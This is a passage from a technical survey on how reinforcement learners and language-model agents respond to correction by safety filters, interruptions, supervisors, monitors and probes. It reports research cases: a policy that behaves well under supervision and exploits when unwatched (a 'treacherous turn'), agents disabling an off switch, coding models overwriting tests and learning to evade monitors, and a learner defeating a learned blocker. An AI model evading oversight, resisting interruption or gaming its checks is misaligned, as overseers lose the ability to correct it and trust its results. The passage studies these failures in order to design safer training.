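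| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept choosing Real as if the supervisor didn't exist, and the supervisor kept stopping them. They could still learn that exploiting in Real is worth 3, because they explored on 10% of steps. This sometimes made the simulated action harmless, so about one visit to Real in 15 went uncorrected. Because of how the program broke ties, both algorithms and empirical Sarsa started with the intended policy, and training moved them to one that earned less.

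Empirical Sarsa's value estimates for Real reflected the supervisor stopping it there, so it picked Sim, where nobody intervenes. This choice shows the adversarial state incentive. The agent had no adversarial policy incentive, so it didn't change its behaviour in Sim to satisfy the supervisor.

Evolution strategies produced a policy that completed the task in Sim, where the supervisor checked its behavior, and passed the test, but then exploited the flaw in Real. Langlois and Everitt compare this to what Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while the stakes are low so that people let it proceed to higher stakes. The algorithm had neither a description of the supervisor's rule nor its derivative. It only compared the total rewards of different policies, and it needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other three algorithms.

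Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the overseer. But correction taught none of the four policies to do the real task properly. They all choose to exploit in Real, so if the overseer left, they would exploit the flaw whenever they got there.

### The off switch and the whisky

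*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes one task in which the learner should accept an interruption and another in which it should avoid damage. In the off-switch task, the learner crosses a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way it must pass through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it for the rest of the episode, which lasts up to 100 steps. It can disable the interruption by stepping on a button, but this makes the route longer. In the whisky task, the learner can drink a bottle of whisky on its way to the goal, which earns it 5 extra points but makes 90% of its later moves random.

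Langlois and Everitt ran the same four algorithms on slightly modified environments. They shrank the whisky grid and made the random moves lead away from the goal more often, so that drinking would still hurt the agent's performance.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

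Each algorithm got one task right and the other wrong. The learners that left the switch alone did so because they ignored changes to their actions, which also made them ignore the harm the whisky would do to them. Virtual Sarsa was the least consistent. Some of its runs alternated between using the button and ignoring it, probably because the learning rate stayed fixed.

A designer can get both right by recording the executed action during interruptions and the chosen action after drinking. Q-learning then ignores the interruptions and learns to avoid drinking. But the designer has to know in advance which changes to the agent's actions are oversight and which are damage.

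### Where the two setups fall

Langlois and Everitt don't discuss policy-side and environment-side training under those names, so placing them in this scheme is an inference from Markgraf and colleagues' definitions of what each critic estimates. One critic rates proposed actions and the other rates executed actions, but both estimate future value with corrections in effect, so both setups can have an adversarial state incentive.

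Both also account for the present correction when they update the policy. This puts them closest to reward maximisation, which also admits an adversarial policy incentive. That incentive is harmless with a perfect filter that depends only on the state and the proposal, because the best the learner can do is propose the best safe action. The two setups have the same optimal values, so neither offers a greater reward for avoiding such a filter.

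The mismatched version described earlier, in which the critic trains on executed actions but the policy update uses the critic's values for proposed actions, is closer to the empirical policy value objective, which counts later corrections but not the present one. Correction-blind learning corresponds to Bellman optimality or the virtual policy value.

Some designs create a state incentive on purpose. If interventions are the only training signal, as in the lander example, the learner's whole task is to prevent them. Pronovost and colleagues prove that such a learner must give up even some actions that nobody would stop, if those actions lead to states where an intervention is unavoidable. When every intervention can be avoided, they treat RLIF as maximising a reward of zero among the policies that avoid them all, so nothing in the objective favours landing over staying in the air.

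*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a related problem called *norm avoidance*, in which a learner acts so that a rule no longer applies to it. Its remedy is to add a separate value function that tracks whether each rule will be defeated later. The learner counts as responsible if it takes an action that makes that rule's defeat more likely than the alternatives would.

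### What an objective rewards and what a method finds

Avoiding correction can increase a policy's reward even if no training method discovers this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish three claims that the word "incentive" can blur. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

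In the off-switch task, pressing the button raises the expected reward for every learner, so the incentive is present for all of them, but it is revealed to empirical Sarsa and hidden from Q-learning. In Simulation-Oversight, the treacherous policy earns the most reward under any training algorithm, but only evolution strategies found it. Two common arguments about gradients and correction are easier to assess if we distinguish whether an incentive is present from whether it is revealed to the learner.

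### Do gradients through the correction create the incentive?

According to the first argument, a learner's reason to evade correction comes from differentiating the corrector. The argument works only if the gradient carries information about how the learner's proposal affects what takes effect, that information points towards evasion, and the reason to evade disappears without the gradient.

The first premise is true whenever the derivative isn't zero. The second depends on the corrector. A projection filter's Jacobian removes the component that pushes against the limit, so the learner can't get past the limit in the present step. The gradient can still favour states where the filter binds less, but only because the return is higher there.

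The third premise is false. Evolution strategies produced agents that pressed the button and fooled the supervisor, without differentiating through either. In the previous section's two-state example, an environment-side learner and a policy-side learner both came to avoid the state with interruptions. The corrected return gives the learner a reason to avoid correction, and a gradient is one way to find out how that return changes.

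Simulation-Oversight also supplies the best objection to this verdict. Let $x$ be the probability that the policy exploits in Sim and $y$ the probability that it exploits in Real. If it always picks Real and never chooses to abort, its average reward is

$$J = 0.9\,\big[(1-x)(2+y)-3x\big] + 0.1x,$$

with slopes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = 0.1-0.9\,(5+y), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial y} = 0.9\,(1-x).$$

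The first slope is always negative and the second is never negative. A gradient that passes through the supervisor's rule therefore trains the treacherous policy, which behaves well in Sim and exploits in Real.

A step-by-step sampling method, such as PPO, that treats the supervisor as part of the environment would instead learn to exploit in Sim and avoid Real, as empirical Sarsa did. It evaluates an action only by what follows it. Exploiting in Sim earns 1 more than completing the task there, so the method's updates follow only the slope of $+0.1$ and raise $x$. The aborts happen in other episodes, so the method can't attribute them to $x$. The result that sampling learners make identical updates in both setups doesn't apply here, because this correction depends on more than the current proposal.

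So when a corrector examines the whole policy, differentiating through the corrector can reveal an incentive that step-by-step learners would otherwise miss. Trying variations of whole policies can also reveal it, but this was slow even with three states, and a large network has far more ways to vary. In practice, training may never find the behaviour without the gradient. The argument therefore gives the wrong source for the incentive, though it may still be a good guide to when to worry.

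### Does hiding the correction remove it?

A learner can respond to something it has no description of. The hospital robot, for example, learns to take the long corridor without knowing why the short one is slow. So although an environment-side learner has neither the corrector's code nor its derivative, that doesn't mean it has no reason to avoid a correction hidden in the environment.

Hiding the correction can even create an incentive to avoid it, as it probably did when Q-learning disabled the button in Riedl and Harrison's grid. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that an agent treats the people who enforce its goals as part of the environment to be shaped, and so has an incentive to change the enforcement if it interferes with a goal. The argument draws on formal work about agents that tamper with their rewards. That work also identifies designs that remove the incentive, such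 as having the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function.

The best reply is that hiding corrections from the learner sometimes works. The step-by-step sampling learner in Simulation-Oversight would never learn to fool the supervisor because it can't connect the aborts to its behaviour in Sim. It would avoid the supervisor instead, which may be easier to notice than deception.

If an incentive is hidden but not removed, a learner can start acting on it when the training method changes. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a program that repeatedly predicts two random numbers. The best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other vary less on the next step, so it's easier to predict. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent didn't exploit this. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains several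 learners at once and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners then often predicted more than 0.5 for the first number, although the scoring method hadn't changed.

An outer training loop responds to effects that the inner learner's updates ignore, and these should include the effects of avoiding correction. If a designer trains a population of Q-learners and keeps those with the highest actual return, the selection step is a form of reward maximisation and favours any copy that happens to disable its off switch.

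Krueger and colleagues' remedy moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. Another test checked whether a learner pursued only its immediate reward. Q-learning sometimes failed this test, even without an outer loop.

### Deep networks

The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action, but a neural network uses the same weights for many states. A deep learner might therefore respond to correction when the theory predicts that it won't, or the reverse. This is the most serious objection to both conclusions, and there is little evidence about it.

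*AI Safety Gridworlds* tested two deep learners, A2C and the Q-learning variant Rainbow, in its original tasks. Each learner had 20 runs of a million steps, and the researchers dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow didn't, as the theory predicts. In the whisky task, Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update rule learned to walk around it.

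But Rainbow's indifference to the switch depended on two details of the program. The researchers had to change the code to update on the executed action, because the original version recorded the proposed one. They also turned off multi-step returns, a standard part of Rainbow that adds up several observed rewards before using the critic's estimate. With three-step returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

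In the two-state example, suppose Q-learning uses a two-step target and already has the correct uninterrupted values. After the agent chooses $a$ in $s_1$, the target is $1+0.5\times0+0.25\times2=1.5$ if an interruption follows and 2 if not. The average of 1.75 is below the 1.9 for action $b$, so the learner starts avoiding the interruption. A designer could switch to a two-step target to speed up learning and lose the safety property without noticing.

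A learner that ignores overrides may still respond to an overseer. In another task from the same suite, a supervisor was present in half the episodes and deducted 30 points if the agent took a shortcut. Both deep learners took the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. Rainbow's update doesn't account for changes to its actions, but this supervisor acted through the reward, which every learner uses. A penalty for being corrected also acts through the reward, so adding one to a learner that ignores overrides could restore its reason to avoid the corrector.

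Policy-gradient methods, which include A2C and PPO, are harder to classify. Langlois and Everitt tested the simplest of them, REINFORCE, on a choice between three options worth 1, 0 and −1, with a corrector that favours whichever options the policy makes unlikely. Evolution strategies learned to prefer the worst option, so that the corrector would mostly execute the best one, and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the best option and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better options and earned −0.54. None of the four objectives describes this behaviour, and Langlois and Everitt leave explaining it to later work.

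Knowing which behaviour the reward favours may not be enough to predict how training will change a large language model. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) trains models on office-like tasks in which a leaked file contains information about whether the session is monitored. Following the written policy earns the most reward in every training episode, so a model gains no extra reward by behaving differently when it is unmonitored. The paper still reports that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight.

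## Correctors that make mistakes

Oh and colleagues prove their guarantee assuming a perfect filter. Real correctors sometimes block harmless actions, let dangerous ones through, or change while the learner is still training. A learner that maximises its return adapts to what the corrector does in practice, including its mistakes.

### Blocking safe actions

Suppose the hospital robot's camera mistakes parked trolleys for people, and the short corridor from the earlier example is full of trolleys instead of people. The learner still spends 15 seconds going through the long corridor, although it could have gone safely through the short one in 10.

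The learner gains by going where the filter makes fewer of these mistakes. This is an adversarial state incentive, though a harmless one here. Policy-side and environment-side training lead to the same choice. Neither learner ever passes a trolley at 2 metres per second, so neither gets data showing that the filter is wrong. A correction-blind learner with some full-speed data would again choose the short corridor, and would lose time there until somebody fixed the camera.

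A filter that blocks too much leaves little for training to improve. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), one filter restricted movement so severely that trained policies did only slightly better than a random policy.

Designers often accept some overblocking so that the filter misses fewer unsafe actions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a filter from a learned world model and its uncertainty. The filter allows only policies that stay safe in every world consistent with the data. As the model improves, the filter restricts the learner less.

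Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, measured this trade-off on a simulated racing car. Their filter limits how quickly the car may use up its clearance $h$ from the walls:

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_t.$$

The filter lets the car lose up to 8% of its clearance per step with $\gamma=0.08$, and up to 55% with $\gamma=0.55$. It assumes normal tyre grip, but the researchers also tested it unadjusted on a slippery track. Each version drove 60 laps per track.

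| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time | Crashes, slippery | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Cautious (0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive (0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjustable | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adjustable filter becomes more cautious when the policy's sensor readings look unfamiliar. It can't detect a slippery track, but it worked in these tests because low grip caused trouble in the sharp corners, which were also unfamiliar to the policy. The policy had finished training before the tests. A learner that trained with this filter would have an incentive to seek out familiar-looking situations, where the filter restricts it less.

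### Missing unsafe actions

Let $m$ be the probability that the corrector misses a particular unsafe action, and let $G$ be the extra reward that the action earns over the best safe one when it gets through. If the corrector catches the action, suppose the learner earns what the safe action would have earned, minus a penalty $p$. Proposing the unsafe action then pays on average when

$$mG > (1-m)\,p.$$

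For example, speeding past people might save the hospital robot 10 seconds, worth 10 points, and the filter might miss 5% of attempts. The penalty for each caught attempt then has to exceed $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$ points for speeding to lower the robot's expected score. Without a penalty, speeding raises the expected score at any miss rate above zero.

This assumes the reward leaves out the harm. If a collision subtracts 1,000 points and speeding causes one 5% of the time, $G$ is $10-50=-40$, so speeding lowers the expected reward even without a filter.

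On average, the two setups push the learner equally towards speeding. On the policy side, the filter's Jacobian blocks the gradient on 95% of steps and passes it unchanged on the other 5%. On the environment side, the critic learns an average over both cases, so its slope is 5% of what it would be without the filter.

False alarms weaken the penalty. If the corrector also penalises the safe action with probability $f$, the unsafe one pays when

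$$mG > (1-m-f)\,p.$$

A corrector that guesses at random has $m=f=0.5$, so no penalty is large enough. A more sensitive corrector can be worth having even if it raises more false alarms. With $G=10$, cutting the miss rate from 30% to 10% while raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 10% lowers the necessary penalty from 4.6 to 1.25.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) make a similar calculation for a language model that learns to write code. The model earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, but it can cheat by overwriting the tests. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, they estimate that cheating earns 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. These figures are consistent if the model loses 3 points whenever the monitor flags it. Cheating then earns $3.5-0.9\times3=0.8$.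 Honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time, so they earn $0.5+0.35\times3=1.55$ before false alarms, which reduce this by $0.1\times3=0.3$ to 1.25.

With the same rewards and a success rate of $s$, honest work has a higher expected reward than cheating only if the monitor's accuracy exceeds $1-s/2$. The threshold is 82.5% for this model and 90% for a model that solves only a fifth of its problems. Wong and colleagues found less cheating when they trained on easier problems. Even without a monitor, only 60% of runs on the easiest set ended in cheating, compared with all runs on the hardest. Expected reward can't explain that difference, because cheating always earns more when nobody checks. Wong and colleagues suggest that when correct solutions are frequent, the model earns more reward for honest work before it discovers the cheat.

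An average miss rate can be misleading. One filter might fail on a random 5% of steps, while another might fail every time the robot is behind a glass door, which happens on 5% of steps. The learner can exploit only the second filter, by seeking out glass doors, where $m$ is 1. Wong and colleagues tested this with simulated monitors that made random errors at a set rate. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Models learned to evade the real monitors during training, so accuracy measured beforehand was a poor guide to how well those monitors would work.

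A filter can also miss dangers that no rule covers. Kushwaha and Biron's filter for a drone in three dimensions covered altitude but left out several velocity and angle limits. The learner broke at least one limit on 6–13% of steps, about as often as an unfiltered learner.

### Correctors that change during training

Some designs update the filter as the learner improves. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continuously updates its filter with the learner's new data. The learner then has to explore actions that the filter doesn't yet allow, because otherwise the filter never gets the data it needs to allow them. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* instead discards the old filter at the start of each round and trains a new one partly on the behaviour of the previous round's policy.

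If the learner's behaviour affects later corrections, it can gain by changing the corrector. Suppose the hospital raises the robot's speed cap to 1.5 after 100 trips without a correction. Driving carefully for those 100 trips now leads to more reward later, whatever the robot does once the cap goes up. Both setups can produce this behaviour if the critic's estimates reach far enough ahead and the state includes the number of trips without a correction. If every training episode ends after one trip, neither setup gives the learner credit for the higher cap.

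The setups differ more in how they handle old data. Suppose that in a logged step the robot proposed 1.6 near a person and the filter executed 1.0. If the cap later rises to 1.5, the environment-side record is out of date because proposing 1.6 now has a different result, but the policy-side record still holds because driving at 1.0 has the same immediate consequences. *FAITH* avoids this problem by training its task policy only on fresh data, while its filter also learns from older data.

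### A margin that stops working

A learned filter can also start to fail without changing, because training moves the learner into situations that the filter's data didn't cover. Kushwaha and Biron studied this in their Koopman filter. They fitted its model to recorded data and added a safety margin for prediction errors, which they set to cover 95% of the errors on data from one policy.

The margin covered 94–96% of errors on new flights by that same policy. On policies produced by reinforcement learning, its coverage fell as low as 3% for simulated drones and 0.2% for a running robot. Coverage was generally worse the more a policy's actions differed from those of the policy that collected the data, so a learner could reduce it just by learning to fly differently, without searching for the model's weaknesses.

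The cause was how they had collected the data. The first policy added very little noise to its commands, so about 97% of the variation in the commands followed from the drone's state. The fit couldn't separate the effect of a command from the effect of the state that prompted it. In one fitted model, a motor's effect had the wrong sign.

Collecting new data with much more noise raised typical coverage on the trained drone policies to 88–96%. Recalculating the margin for a new policy while keeping the old model also restored coverage, but it made the margin 5 to 13 times larger. The motors then had too little power to meet the altitude limits reliably.

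For a walking robot and a running robot, more varied data didn't help enough, so Kushwaha and Biron also adjusted the margin $\rho$ during training:

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho + g\,(0.95 - c),$$

where $g$ is a step size and $c$ is 1 if the margin covered the latest error and 0 if it didn't. A miss raises the margin by $0.95g$ and a success lowers it by $0.05g$, so the two balance at 95% coverage. When they kept the margin fixed instead, violations of the speed limit rose from 2.4% to 31.9% of steps for the walker and from 0% to 72.3% for the runner.

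Poor coverage matters only when the learner is close to a limit. The drones were close to one on at most 3% of steps, and the policies trained with a correction penalty were nearly safe even with the filter off. The runner was close to its limit on 99% of steps.

To get a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model, Kushwaha and Biron freeze the policy and filter after training, then count unsafe episodes. If at most 4 of 200 episodes are unsafe, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. They certified 68 of 80 policies with a similar test on 300 episodes. The walker needed larger margins to pass, which cut its return from 2,546 to 318. Any further training invalidates the certificate.

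### Following a learned filter's derivative

The derivative of a learned filter comes from the fitted model and can differ from the derivative of the true danger. Suppose the true danger near people equals the robot's speed $a$. A designer fits a curve to data from speeds below 1 and gets the estimate $a - 0.1a^3$. This is off by at most 0.1 within the data, but it peaks at a speed of about 1.8 and then falls, while the true danger keeps rising. A filter that blocks any action with an estimated danger above 1 will block speeds between about 1.15 and 2.42 and allow faster ones.

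At a speed of 2, the estimate's slope is $-0.2$. A learner that follows this slope to reduce the estimated danger will speed up, although the real danger rises. A learner that doesn't have the slope can reach the same speeds by trial and error. If its proposals vary around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, about one in twelve exceeds 2.42 and gets through. Trial and error takes longer because the learner learns nothing about the gap from most trials.

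A system can still use a learned derivative when the filter is left in the environment. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the filter itself takes a fixed number of gradient steps on a learned safety critic to find a safe action near the proposal. If that search fails, the filter uses a learned fallback policy.

### Human overseers

A person's corrections don't come with a derivative. If a nurse stops the hospital robot at 1.6 metres per second, the log records the stop but not how a slightly lower speed would have changed the nurse's decision. A single yes-or-no decision has no useful slope anyway, and although the probability of a stop does, estimating it takes many decisions in similar situations. Environment-side training with a sampling method avoids this problem because it needs only the results.

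To send gradients through the nurse's decisions, a designer has to train a model of the nurse and differentiate the model. A model can predict decisions well and still have the wrong slope. Suppose its estimated probability of a stop differs from the true one by $0.02\sin(20a)$. The estimate is never off by more than two percentage points, but its slope can be off by 0.4. If the true slope is 0.3, the estimated slope can have the wrong sign.

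The model also learns only from situations the nurse has seen, and it becomes outdated if the nurse's habits change. The resulting errors bias the training, but if the model only supplies gradients and the nurse still supervises the robot, the nurse can stop a dangerous action. If the model replaces the nurse, its errors also let dangerous actions through. Saunders and colleagues (2017) saw a learner defeat a learned blocker that had taken over from a human overseer.

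### Corrections in language-model training

Language-model agents act by writing text, which can include *tool calls*, instructions to other software such as to book a flight. A guard can check each call before it runs. In *OSGuard* (2026), the guard blocks an unsafe action and gives the reason. The agent then proposes another action from the same state, up to a fixed number of tries.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, found that telling an agent which rule it had broken, instead of only refusing the call, reduced repeated blocked calls and raised task success for four of five models. Their guard can also rewrite a call by searching for a similar one that the rules allow, much like a projection.

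These guards correct agents that have already been trained. If a guard ran during training, its refusals and rewrites would be part of the environment, because the guard's reply reaches the model as text and no gradient passes through it. If refusals carry no penalty and the agent can always retry, training would do little to stop the agent from proposing forbidden calls. A limit on retries would act as a small penalty.

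A guard can also correct the model while it is still writing. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) offers a guard that either returns written advice or masks the *tokens* (short pieces of text) that would produce an unsafe call. A token mask can be part of the policy, so gradients can pass through it as they do for masked moves in a game.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a large model whose training already uses masks this way, though not for safety. When the model generates text, the sampler masks out very unlikely tokens. The developers save these masks and apply them again when they compute the update. *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives the formula, which is equivalent to the one for masked moves.

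Ignoring the mask distorts the update. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2 and the mask removes other tokens with a combined probability of 0.5. The sampler then picks the token with probability 0.4. If the update uses the unmasked probability of 0.2, the token's probability appears to have halved even though the policy hasn't changed.

A corrector can also read the model's *activations*, the internal values it computes while processing text. A *probe* is a small classifier that turns them into a score $z$ for something unwanted, such as cheating. If $\rho(z)$ is the cost of a score and $\tau$ is the text the model writes, the gradient of the average cost has two parts:

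$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\rho'(z)\,\nabla_\theta z\big].$$

Training against the first part makes the model less likely to write high-scoring text, while training against the second changes the activations so that the same text scores lower. Treating the score as an ordinary penalty keeps only the first part, so the correction is environment-side.

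*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on an arithmetic task in which the answer was in a file the model wasn't allowed to open. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100%. Penalties based on the score nearly eliminated this behavior, with or without the second part of the gradient, and the share of honest solutions reached 96–98%.

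When gradients passed through the probe's score, its accuracy on held-out examples fell from 98% to 57%, where 50% is chance, but it stayed at 87–90% when they did not. A newly trained probe reached 97–98% accuracy in every case. The choice of setup therefore hardly affected the model's behaviour on this task, but it strongly affected whether the original corrector still worked afterwards.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to be less harmful using gradients through probe scores. Models trained against a fixed probe still commonly gave harmful answers. Updating the probe after every training step reduced these answers substantially, although the models often reinterpreted a harmful request as a harmless one instead of refusing it.

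Fel and colleagues compared this method with one in which a frozen copy of the original model scored the text, with no gradient through the score. With the frozen copy, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 on two models, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 with the updated probes. A fixed probe reads activations that training can change, while a frozen copy reads only the finished text. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient, because the two methods also used different kinds of detector. Each setting had only one run, and the less harmful models also answered fewer harmless requests.

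Equal penalty weights don't make such comparisons fair either. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) points out that a penalty on activations and a penalty on the reward have different units and reach the model by different routes, so it compares whole training procedures.

A designer can also drop the samples that a monitor flags instead of penalising them. The only cheating left in the learner's data is then the cheating that the monitor missed. Deleting interrupted episodes creates the same bias. When Fel and colleagues removed the attempts that opened the forbidden file, only one of three runs learned to solve the task honestly. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, dropping flagged samples worked no better than penalising them when the monitor was another language model. Heavier penalties suppressed cheating more but made evasion more likely. The heaviest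 penalty grew with the monitor's score, and 40% of the runs that used it ended up producing mostly wrong answers.

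## Blocking the learner's influence on its overseer

A designer may want to keep the hospital robot's speed cap in training, so that the robot learns to work within it, but give the robot no credit for getting the cap raised. The methods in this section block a chosen way for the learner's actions to affect its reward. Some do this by changing the gradient, and others by changing the reward or the feedback.

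### Treating the cap as a constant

Suppose a supervisor sets the cap after watching the robot pass the nurses' station. Let $x$ be how much the robot slows down there. Slowing down raises the cap to $c(x) = 1 + x/2$ but costs time, so the reward is $R = c - x^2/2$. A *stop-gradient*, written $\mathrm{sg}$, uses the cap's value as usual when computing the reward and treats it as a constant when computing the update:

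$$\frac{d}{dx}R\big(x,\,c(x)\big) = \frac{\partial R}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial c}\,c'(x) = -x + \tfrac12,$$

$$\frac{d}{dx}R\big(x,\,\mathrm{sg}[c(x)]\big) = \frac{\partial R}{\partial x} = -x.$$

With the first update, training settles at $x = 0.5$, and the robot slows down to get a higher cap. The second update drops the term for the robot's influence on the cap, so training settles at $x = 0$. The $\mathrm{sg}$ operator is an instruction to the software, and the common machine-learning libraries provide it. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, point out that it isn't a mathematical function, because no function can equal its input everywhere and have zero slope everywhere.

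A stop-gradient blocks only influence that reaches the learner as a derivative. If the learner earns 1 at $x=0$ and 1.125 at $x=0.5$, a sampling update that tries both still raises $x$, even though nobody differentiated the cap. In policy-side training, a stop-gradient on the current correction also doesn't remove what the critic has learned about later corrections.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

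Stop-gradients have a side effect even where they work, and the clearest analysis of it concerns forecasters. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers a forecaster whose published forecast changes the odds of the event. The forecaster is scored with a *strictly proper scoring rule*, under which an honest forecast earns the highest expected score as long as forecasts don't affect outcomes. Most work on scoring rules makes that assumption, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces it to an explicit statement by McCarthy in 1956.

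In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is $p$, the true probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

A forecast is accurate only if $f(p)=p$, which happens at the *fixed points* 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic scoring rule, accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82. But a forecast of 100% makes the true probability 94.6% and has an expected score of 0.892, the highest possible. A forecaster that maximises its expected score would forecast a bank run with certainty, because that forecast makes the outcome easier to predict.

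Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this conflict is typical. If $f$ comes from a sufficiently smooth random distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. For events with two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as desired, though the stakes then vary enormously from one probability to another. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this.

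With a stop-gradient, the forecaster adjusts $p$ to match $f(p)$ while treating $f(p)$ as fixed. Training can settle only where the two are equal, so the final forecast is accurate. In the bank example, training moves a starting forecast of 50% down to 10% and one of 70% up to 90%. The point at 60% is unstable because any small error there grows.

The forecaster no longer has an incentive to cause a bank run, but it may still cause one. If it forecasts 90%, the forecast is accurate partly because readers believed it, and the forecaster reached 90% instead of 10% only because of where it started. Treutlein and Hudson still prefer this to a forecaster that picks among outcomes to raise its score. They consider forecasts about things the forecaster can't influence even safer.

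Ordinary training on observed outcomes already includes the stop-gradient, because the outcome arrives as data and the update differentiates only the forecast's score. If a designer switches to policy gradients or Q-learning, the learner gets credit for its effect on the outcome. The same happens if a search over training settings keeps whichever forecaster scored best, for the reason Krueger and colleagues gave about outer training loops.

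### Leaving one path out of the reward

Trial and error can't teach a learner to exploit a route that doesn't affect its reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) therefore change what the learner maximises. They divide the state into an ordinary part $S$ and a *delicate* part $Z$. A delicate state, such as a person's political views or the machinery that computes the reward, is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately.

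In the influence diagram, arrows run from the action to both parts of the state, and from both parts to the reward. The method deletes the arrows that lead into later delicate states from the learner's actions and from the ordinary state. If $U$ is the return, $Z_a$ the delicate state that follows action $a$, and $\bar a$ a default action, then the objective changes from

$$U(a, Z_a) \quad\text{to}\quad U(a, Z_{\bar a}).$$

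The learner gets credit for what its action achieves in a world where the delicate state develops as it would have under the default, so it has no incentive to control that state.

In the worked example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary learner pushes the person in and takes the short way. The path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and computes rewards as though the person were still standing there. The short way then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way.

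But the agent still reacts to changes it didn't seek. When 10% of its actions are random, it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident, and then it takes the short way. The hospital robot would behave similarly if its designers treated the cap as delicate. They would calculate the reward with the cap at 1. Slowing down by 0.5 at the nurses' station would then earn 0.875 instead of 1.125, so a sampling learner would stop slowing down there. If the hospital raised the cap anyway, the robot could use the extra speed.

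The designer has to know a good deal about the world to leave out a path. The causal diagram must be right, and the delicate state must be at least partly observable. Experiments alone can't reveal path-specific effects over more than one time step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. The designer also has to specify how the delicate state would develop without the learner's influence. The most principled way is to simulate a trusted default policy. Rougher ways are to use a rule for how the state usually changes or to hold it at its current value.

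The last requirement, *stability*, is that actions not aimed at the delicate state seldom harm it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, where readers grow more interested in whatever topics they see. They treated readers' preferences as the delicate state. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. But as with the forecaster, some influence remained after the incentive for it was removed. Even random recommendations changed readers' tastes, and accurate ones changed them faster because they repeated the same topics.

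### Asking about one action while taking another

A learner can also influence an overseer who rates its actions instead of changing them. Suppose staff rate the hospital robot on a terminal, and the robot can bump the terminal, which adds 10 points to the next rating. Staff would give 1 for delivering and 0 for bumping. If the robot learns from ratings of what it just did, it receives 1 for delivering and 10 for bumping, so it learns to bump.

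In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It executes one and asks the overseer to rate the other, called the *query*. The update uses only the query and its rating. If the robot bumps the terminal half the time, the bumps raise the average rating of every query by 5 points. Delivering then averages 6 and bumping averages 5, so delivering keeps its true advantage of 1 point.

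For a sampling update, write $k$ for the query, $\delta(s,k)$ for its honest rating and $b$ for the points that tampering adds. The expected update is

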